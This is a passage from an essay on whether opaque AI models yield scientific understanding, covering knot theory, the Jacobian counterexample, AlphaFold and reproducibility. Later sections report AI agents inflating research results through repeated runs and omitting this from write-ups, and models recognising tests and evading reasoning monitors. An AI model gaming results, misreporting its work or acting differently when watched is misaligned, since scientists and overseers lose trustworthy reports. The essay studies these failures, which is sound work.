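To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched without cutting it. Some invariants, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) found a previously unknown connection between the signature and this geometry, and they describe how they found it in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*.

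The team, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, calculated the signature and about a dozen geometric invariants for about 2.7 million knots, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right for 78 per cent of the knots it had not been trained on, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent, and it was never wrong by more than 2. This was good evidence that the geometry and the signature were connected, but it did not show how.

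The researchers then used gradients, as in a saliency map, to measure how sensitive the network was to each invariant. Three numbers stood out, all describing the thickest possible tube around the knot. The tube's surface would form a parallelogram if it were cut open and laid flat. One number, λ, is the length of the side that runs along the knot. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that gives the length and direction of the side that goes once around the tube. A second network, trained on these three numbers alone, did as well as the first.

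The mathematicians combined the numbers into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and it is usually close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i. Its slope is −18.6 and its signature is −8, so the slope differs from twice the signature by 2.6.

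The team first conjectured that this gap could never be larger than a fixed multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus a constant:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature. Several large sets of knots agreed with the conjecture. The researchers then tried to break it with about 36,000 knots that they had built from braids for the purpose, and some of these were counterexamples.

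Davies and colleagues explain why the conjecture fails. Suppose that three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and somebody gives them q full twists. When q is large, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the gap is about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however large q becomes, so no choice of constants can work. The theorem that the team eventually proved allows for this:

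|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

The injectivity radius, inj(K), measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest. Heavy twisting makes this radius small, which allows a larger gap. Most knots do not have a very small radius. Based on the data, c appears to be no more than about 0.3.

Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved, so Duede is right that the network's opacity does not weaken the theorem. The proof was necessary because further tests on random knots would probably have continued to support the failed conjecture.

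### How opaque was the knot network?

One objection to Duede is that the researchers did interpret the network when they measured its sensitivity to each input. He replies that the inputs were never hidden, since the mathematicians had chosen them and knew what they meant. He adds that instead of using gradients, the team could have trained networks on different combinations of invariants and compared their accuracy.

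The mathematicians knew what μ was, but they did not know that the network depended on it, which is a fact about the network. The argument that the inputs were never hidden is therefore unconvincing. Duede's point about trying combinations is better. The search would have been tedious but possible, since a dozen invariants make only 220 groups of three and the team could train a network within several hours on one machine.

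The team's other discovery fits Duede's account less well. It concerns a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain graph contains enough information to calculate a certain polynomial. Some of these graphs have 362,880 points, so nobody could have tried every combination of points. A network predicted the polynomials well, and gradients showed that one type of edge was especially important to its predictions. Davis (2021) notes in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the researchers had not anticipated this. The finding led them to a way of dividing each graph into two parts, and then to a theorem. The proof does not depend on the gradients, but the mathematicians might not have thought of the theorem without them. Interpretability can therefore help people make a discovery even if they don't need it to justify the result.

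Davis thinks the network contributed little to the knot theorem. It had about 200,000 parameters but showed only that three numbers largely determine the signature. With so few inputs and millions of examples, he argues, conventional statistics would probably have shown the same. Davies and colleagues themselves found that a linear model based on the slope alone was also 78 per cent accurate. If Davis is right, the theorem still supports Duede's view of justification, but it is poor evidence that mathematicians need opaque models to make discoveries.

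Duede's argument works best when testing an idea takes little time or money. A false conjecture may waste a few months of a mathematician's time, but a drug company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on clinical trials before learning that its network had relied on a shortcut. The company would have good reason to examine the network first, even though the trials would provide the justification.

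### Proofs and counterexamples from AI

By 2026, AI systems were also finding proofs and counterexamples themselves. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his casual post.

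The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point (x, y, z) into another point. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map cannot send two points to the same place when they are close enough together. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can reverse it. With u = 1 + xy, the counterexample is

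F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points with school arithmetic, and checking the determinant takes only a little more algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the example with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but still open in two.

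We can be certain of this without knowing how Fable found the map, but mathematicians still wanted to know why such a map exists. Terence Tao discussed the question a day after the announcement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, but they all cancel out. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

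He then gave a geometric explanation. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three linear ones, L₁L₂L₃, can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways: L₁ and L₂L₃, L₂ and L₁L₃, or L₃ and L₁L₂. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the factors in a pair have no root in common and their relative scale is fixed, no other nearby pair has the same product. A counterexample needs this behaviour. The remaining step is to find a slice of the set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice works, but Tao writes on What's new that he has no "completely satisfactory" geometric explanation for this.

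Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that AI systems do not explain their answers. The paper explains which combinations of variables appear in the map, but describes explaining its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's calculation produces the coefficients too. In this case mathematicians had a justified result first and most of an explanation soon afterwards.

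The counterexample is short and therefore easy to check, but many proofs are long. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers that lacked Lean code.

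Mathematicians can use a Lean proof to be sure of a theorem without following the argument or knowing how the model found it. But someone still has to understand the theorem's statement, including its definitions, to know what the code proves. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's estimate that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

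Mathematicians had a similar experience in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof was controversial. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

### Authors who must explain their proofs

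The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worried that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference, and that they themselves would be overwhelmed by submissions. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

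STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantive use. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission, and nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

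The rules require authors to understand the theorem and its proof, but not how the model found them. This is sensible in mathematics, because the finished proof contains all the reasons for believing the theorem. The video is an imperfect test, since reviewers cannot interrupt it with questions and authors may use AI to prepare it. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and they will not announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

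### Does a good prediction bring understanding?

Outside mathematics, a network's prediction usually comes without anything like a proof that its user can study. Vincenzo Innocente and Michael Tyka worried in 2016 that scientists would be left with answers but no insight. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent, rather than the model's opacity or complexity.

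Sullivan's first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie scattered over a board. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. To find out whether such preferences had segregated real cities, researchers needed evidence about why people move. They would have learned nothing more about cities by tracking each coin or reading the code of a computer version.

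Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Evidence for the link | What people can learn from it, in her view |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical conditions from health records | Partial | That records can predict disease, and which patterns deserve further research |
| A network that recognises melanoma in photographs of skin | Extensive, because doctors already judge moles by appearance | Why a particular mole may need a biopsy |
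| A network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites | Very weak | That such predictions are possible, but not what causes sexual orientation |

Deep Patient did surprisingly badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had been tested was little help in predicting the disease. This suggests that some of its other predictions reflected doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases themselves.

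Given five photographs of each person, the orientation network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan objects that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

Her comparison shows that link uncertainty limits understanding. Because all three networks are equally opaque, it cannot rule out that opacity limits understanding too. Testing that would require comparing a transparent model with an opaque one on the same subject. The aftershock models come close to such a test. They were about equally accurate, but only the formula let seismologists see that doubling the distance from the fault halves the odds of an aftershock.

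### Sullivan's critics

In a 2022 reply to Sullivan in *Erkenntnis*, the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that her claim depends on what "understanding" means. If it means something fairly weak, her claim is defensible but not very significant. If it means being able to explain a phenomenon, they think people's poor understanding of deep networks does limit what the networks can help them understand.

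In *Minds and Machines* the same year, Florian Boge distinguished between not knowing how a network computes its output and not knowing what it has learned. People who use Schelling's model may not know how the program works, but they know that a coin stands for a household and a move for a change of address. But nobody decides in advance what the intermediate quantities in a deep network stand for, and they may not stand for anything scientists have a concept of.

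Doctors know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but this does not prove that the melanoma network uses the same features as they do. DeGrave's team examined skin cancer classifiers and found that they also used the colour balance of the photograph. The team had to make the classifiers less opaque to find this out, so link uncertainty and opacity are not as separate as Sullivan's argument requires.

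Sullivan accepts part of this, saying that a model would give people little understanding if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, partly because saliency maps can show roughly what a network relies on. This is optimistic, given that some popular types of map hardly change when researchers replace a network's parameters with random numbers.

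She also considers the worry that once there is enough evidence for the link, all the understanding comes from the evidence and none from the model. She answers that Schelling's model still helps to explain segregation after researchers have tested it. That is true, because anyone can see the mechanism in Schelling's model. But if researchers found out what causes schizophrenia, doctors would explain the disease by those causes. Deep Patient might still predict who will develop it, but it is hard to see what the model would add to the explanation.

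### What did AlphaFold solve?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it can do. In a 2012 article in *Science*, Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the protein-folding problem into three questions:

- How do physical forces make a given sequence of amino acids take a given shape?
- How do proteins fold so fast?
- Can a computer predict a protein's shape from its sequence?

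The speed of protein folding is puzzling because a chain has so many possible shapes. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. At 10 trillion shapes a second, a protein would need about 10²⁷ years to go through them all. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they cannot be folding by going through shapes at random.

AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting protein structure, at least for most single proteins. In a 2020 competition, research groups had to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best group's was nearly three times as large. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David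 Baker, who designs new proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. It relies heavily on comparisons with related sequences from other species and is much less accurate when few are available. Researchers disagree about how much physics it has learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could distinguish accurate structures from inaccurate ones without any related sequences, which suggests that it had learned something like the energy of a folded protein.

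Matthew Masters and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models, which also predict where smaller molecules attach to a protein. When they replaced the amino acids that hold such a molecule in place, it should no longer have attached, but the models often put it in the same position. The two studies tested different abilities, so AlphaFold may have learned some of the physics of folding while relying on familiar patterns for attachment.

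Biologists have nevertheless used AlphaFold's predictions to understand other things. In 2024 a team studying fertilisation used it to look for sperm proteins that fit together. It predicted that a protein called Tmem81 forms a complex with two others already known to be essential. Experiments supported the prediction, and male zebrafish without Tmem81 were infertile. The team had a better explanation of how sperm attach to eggs, although nobody could explain how AlphaFold had made the prediction.

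As Sullivan emphasizes, it matters which question scientists are asking. Thousands of laboratory structures link AlphaFold's predictions to real proteins, so scientists can use the predictions to explain what a protein does. The same evidence does not explain why the protein folds as it does.

### Which goals in physics need interpretable models?

Physicists also need different kinds of understanding for different purposes. Gambhir and colleagues classify goals in physics by how much interpretability and explainability each requires. They use "explainability" to mean a connection with existing knowledge. Fast imitations of existing simulations need little interpretability, but an analysis that other scientists have to reproduce needs a lot, whether or not its physics is correct, because they must be able to follow it and find faults. A claim of a new discovery needs both interpretability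 and explainability.

Simple models can also leave things unexplained. Cosmologists use a short formula to describe how matter is distributed in a halo of dark matter. They can see how each parameter changes the curve, but they do not know why halos follow it. A large simulation of the universe follows Newton's law of gravity, which is well understood, but the simulation does not explain why galaxies have the shapes they do. Physicists often need another, simpler theory for that.

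Gambhir and colleagues illustrate discovery with a program that searches for formulae. Suppose that it describes the gravitational energy of two bodies as

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³.

Newton's theory contains only the first term. A physicist in Newton's position could blame the program for not producing a simpler formula, lose trust in the result, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for an orbiting planet. If an opaque network had improved accuracy by the same amount, the physicist would have known that Newton's theory was missing something, but not what to look for.

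Gambhir and colleagues conjecture that any model with predictive value must be at least partly interpretable or explainable. The conjecture is hard to test because they do not say how much interpretation is enough. They mention AlphaFold alongside models they consider neither interpretable nor explainable, whose role in science they call questionable. But they add that AlphaFold's predictions rest on biochemical principles. Its success suggests that knowing such principles can be enough for some scientific purposes, even if nobody can follow the computation.

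### Illusions of understanding

In a March 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more but understand less, and that scientists might not notice. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation of how the devices worked. Messeri and Crockett think scientists may similarly mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding.

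Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Scientists may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. They may also think that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. If these illusions lead many laboratories to rely on the same tools, the laboratories may all neglect the same questions and make the same mistakes. Messeri and Crockett compare this to farmers all growing one crop, which makes the harvest larger but leaves it vulnerable to a single pest.

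Some evidence suggests that research is narrowing. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower. This fits the warning about neglected questions. However, the study did not measure understanding, and ambitious scientists may be more likely to take up AI.

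One could reply to Messeri and Crockett that scientists have long relied on work they do not understand. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or checked every part of it. Scientists who depend on colleagues can also overestimate their own understanding. However, someone understood each part of the physics experiment and could answer questions about it, which may not be true of an opaque network.

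Mario Krenn and colleagues took a more hopeful view in *Nature Reviews Physics* in 2022. They argued that AI can contribute to understanding by revealing things people cannot otherwise observe, or by suggesting ideas that people then develop. In principle, an AI system could also understand something itself and teach it to scientists. The natural slope of a knot is a good example of an idea that people developed, since mathematicians now know of a connection they had missed. But finding it took them a lot of work after the network made its predictions, and Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will see no need for such work.

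Krenn and colleagues used a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing an exact calculation. Laboratories could use a similar test to guard against illusions of understanding, by asking researchers to predict how a result would change under new conditions before they run the model. Seismologists who know the aftershock formula could do this in their heads for a fault that slipped four times as far, but they could not work it out from the deep network's parameters.

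## Does the answer change for general-purpose AI systems?

The networks that scientists argued about in 2016 each did one job, such as choosing which particle collisions to keep. Many scientists now also use language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results. A scientist can ask an agent to write a program, run an experiment with it and report what happened.

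Opacity can matter less with general-purpose AI systems than it did with earlier models. If a language model writes ten lines of code that fit a logistic regression, anybody can read and rerun the code without knowing how the model came up with it. Opacity matters more when the model's own judgement is the result. If a sociologist has a language model label each of 10,000 interview answers as hopeful or resigned, other researchers have no program to read, and they need the same model to repeat the work.

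### Secret models and reproducibility

Scientists who insist on interpretable AI may not be able to get it from general-purpose systems. Many of the most capable language models run only on computers the developer controls, so users can send text and receive answers but cannot see or copy the parameters. Gambhir and colleagues think that such models often serve better as assistants to science than as scientific models. They also define a model as a fixed function whose parameters have already been fitted to data. A company can change the parameters and keep the name, so two laboratories that report using the same model a month apart may have used different functions.

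Companies sometimes change or withdraw the AI models that scientists use. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, about what guessing would achieve. OpenAI let users request a dated version but otherwise gave them the current one. In March 2023 OpenAI also gave users a few days' notice that it would close Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had relied on Codex, and OpenAI then agreed to let researchers keep using it.

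AI research is usually easier to repeat than research in other sciences, because people can copy the code, the data and the model. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility. Results reproducibility means that repeating the method gives statistically similar numbers. Inferential reproducibility means that the conclusion still holds when the experimental set-up changes. Once a company has withdrawn a model, nobody can check the sociologist's numbers by running it again. Other researchers can still label the same interviews with several different models and see whether the conclusion holds. That would be better evidence about the interviews, unless the models share a bias.

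Some developers publish their models' parameters, so a laboratory can store a copy with its data. The laboratory still won't understand the model, but it can run the same one in ten years. For labelling interviews, being able to rerun the model may matter more than getting a slightly higher score from one whose parameters are secret.

Outsiders occasionally get better access to a secret model by agreement. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning for an independent assessment (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. To its credit, METR discloses this at the top of the post, but readers cannot tell whether the arrangement kept anything out.

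### Can a model describe its own work?

An X-ray classifier produces only a label, but a language model will also explain its answer if asked, and the explanation may be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned a different method for doing it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave a plausible reason instead of the real one.

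Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested written reasoning more systematically that year. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

A mistaken account of how a model added two numbers does little harm, because anybody can check the sum. An agent's account of an experiment that took days is harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI, in which the task was to invent a method for post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned from text. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

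The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from a practice that Epoch AI did not allow. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

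The practice was to run almost the same training again and again. Results vary by chance from run to run, so repetition makes it more likely that a useless method will look good at least once. Suppose that such a method beats the baseline by an impressive margin in one run out of 20. In ten independent runs, the chance of at least one impressive result is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A reader who sees only the best run cannot know this. The models' reasoning shows that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the network during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

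Epoch AI also tried two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper.

| Model | Knew about SDPO? | Result | What the write-up left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain | The repeated runs, and most of its debt to earlier methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement | Most of the detail about the repeated runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The best of the four, but below SDPO | That it had started from SDPO |
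| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Below SDPO | How little its main novelty had contributed |

Astra had even searched the starting code for the letters "SDPO". In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still did not match the original result. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models were cheating, confused or merely inconsistent. The write-ups contained few outright falsehoods, but they described mechanisms at length without mentioning that the mechanisms did little, a familiar fault in papers by people too. These early results come from one task and don't show how often agents mislead scientists in other fields, but they do show that a clear and detailed report from an agent is weak evidence that the work succeeded.

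Epoch AI's researchers found all of this by reading the records of what the agents had done, without having to understand the networks. This is Creel's third kind of transparency, knowledge of the run. A laboratory can demand similar records for any agent, covering every run, including the failures, and the code for each. Somebody then has to read it all, and Owen and Bye point out that this takes away part of the benefit of using AI for research.

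Experts may also be needed to judge whether the work answers the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the scientists who had written the original papers rejected both results. Few laboratories have someone who has already solved the problem and can judge the AI's answer. Checking is easier in mathematics, because a program such as Lean can verify an AI's proof even if the AI describes it misleadingly.

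### When a system recognises a test

Computational reliabilists would say that scientists can trust an agent once it has a good enough record. This assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did under test. Distribution shift can break that assumption for any model. Many language models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

A language model could learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anybody intending it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this in diesel cars. It detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over, so the results badly misled regulators.

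OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Mowshowitz expects later versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. The findings are a reason to worry about this, but more frequent signs of recognition in one model do not establish that it will happen.

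A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model does something wrong in 3 per cent of tasks whenever it takes them to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, its error rate under test is 0.01 × 3 per cent, or 0.03 per cent. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without a mistake is

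(1 − 0.0003)^1000 ≈ 0.74.

By the rule of three, a perfect score on 1,000 cases would mean an error rate below 0.3 per cent. The true rate in use is ten times that limit, and no number of extra tests of the same kind would reveal it.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations, removing the older model's last reply and having the new model write another. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations, so by this measure it did not distinguish between the two. It labelled almost 100 per cent of traditional tests as evaluations.

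The method also lets OpenAI compare its forecasts with what happens after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across several models, half of such forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real tools.

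They also compared their forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change from the previous model. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but where the rate changed by at least half, it was closer for 8 of 11. It cannot measure misbehaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and some kinds are visible only if the model's written reasoning stays readable. Even so, publishing a forecast and then checking it builds a better track record than publishing a test score alone.

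Most of this research concerns misconduct such as deception, and it gives scientists little reason to think that a language model labels interviews differently when it is being tested. A cautious laboratory could still borrow the idea by mixing cases with known answers into the agent's ordinary work. External researchers can do something similar with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

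Researchers can also look inside the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested. Behavioural tests alone could have suggested this, but confirming it would have been hard without looking inside the model. In cases like this, interpretability can help people decide how far to trust a model's track record, which reliabilists usually offer as a substitute for interpretability.

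### Amodei against Hendrycks and Hiscott

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Training a language model is more like growing it than building it, so developers cannot predict or rule out behaviour such as deception. A deceptive model is also unlikely to deceive people where they can easily catch it. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and he set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He thought extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked.

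One of his reasons for optimism was an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The experiment is weaker support than it looks, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

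Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the following month with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They objected to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts do and how they interact. They first argued that a decade of this work had produced little of practical use. In 2023, for example, Google DeepMind researchers put a great deal of work into explaining how a 70-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions. Their explanation was partial, and it fitted less well when they replaced the letters A to D with other letters. In March 2025 another DeepMind team said it would give sparse autoencoders less priority because a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests.

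Their deeper objection was that there may be no short explanation to find. A language model can fill a terabyte of storage, and nobody has reason to expect that a person could grasp a summary of it that was also accurate. Meteorologists do not predict a storm by following each molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended starting from large-scale patterns in a network's activity, an approach known as representation engineering. In a simple version, researchers record a layer's activations x while the model processes honest and dishonest statements, and subtract one average from the other:

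v = mean(x, honest) − mean(x, dishonest).

Researchers can then measure how far new activations point in the direction v, or add a multiple of v to the activations and see whether the model becomes more honest. They can do both without knowing how the network computes v.

The argument about size is persuasive against a complete explanation that one person could hold in mind, but less so against a large catalogue that people search when they have a question, as biologists search a genome. Amodei's brain scan does not require a complete explanation either, since doctors find tumours with scanners although nobody can explain the whole brain. A weakness of representation engineering is that v might measure confidence instead of honesty if the honest statements in the examples also happened to sound more confident. Researchers have to rule this out with further experiments, as they do with a heatmap.

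Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work, had taken a middle position earlier that May. He argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would reliably find deceptive AI, so developers should use both and expect each to miss things. This seems the most reasonable view of the evidence so far. A model that recognises tests may deceive people who judge it only by its behaviour, and even an unreliable reading of its activations can help them decide what to investigate.

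Nanda's team and Anthropic's have since turned away from complete reverse-engineering, which brings them closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still called for research on looking inside models, but alongside better training, monitoring and laws that require companies to disclose risks. Anthropic still does not rely mainly on tools for looking inside models, and little time remains to meet the 2027 goal. But partial methods have already helped reveal test awareness, so doubts about complete explanations are no reason to abandon this research.

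### Are Baldi's two positions consistent?

Pierre Baldi encouraged scientists to use opaque networks in 2016 and was very worried about large language models by 2023. In the interview with Zierler, he compared his work to that of an expert in linear regression, who can help economists, psychologists and physicists by drawing a line through their data. One of his projects with doctors was a network that finds polyps, small growths in the bowel, during a colonoscopy. It draws a box around each polyp and takes about 20 milliseconds per video frame, so it can keep up with the examination by checking about every fifth frame.

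None of the difficulties in this section applies strongly to that network. The hospital can keep a fixed copy, the network writes no report, and nothing suggests that it could distinguish a test from a real patient. A doctor watching the screen can also see whether the box contains a polyp. Baldi told Zierler that large particle physics collaborations often require researchers to show that a method works on simulated data, and to publish that result, before they apply it to real data. He could therefore recommend such tools and fear language models without contradicting himself.

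Baldi's comparison with the brain does not explain why he worried more about language models than about polyp detectors. If scientists may trust a polyp detector because they already trust brains they don't understand, they may trust a language model for the same reason, and perhaps with more justification, since it behaves more like a person. Baldi thought that GPT-4 had essentially passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people cannot reliably tell it from a human. People's ability to test polyp detectors thoroughly and see their mistakes is what supports his advice on them.

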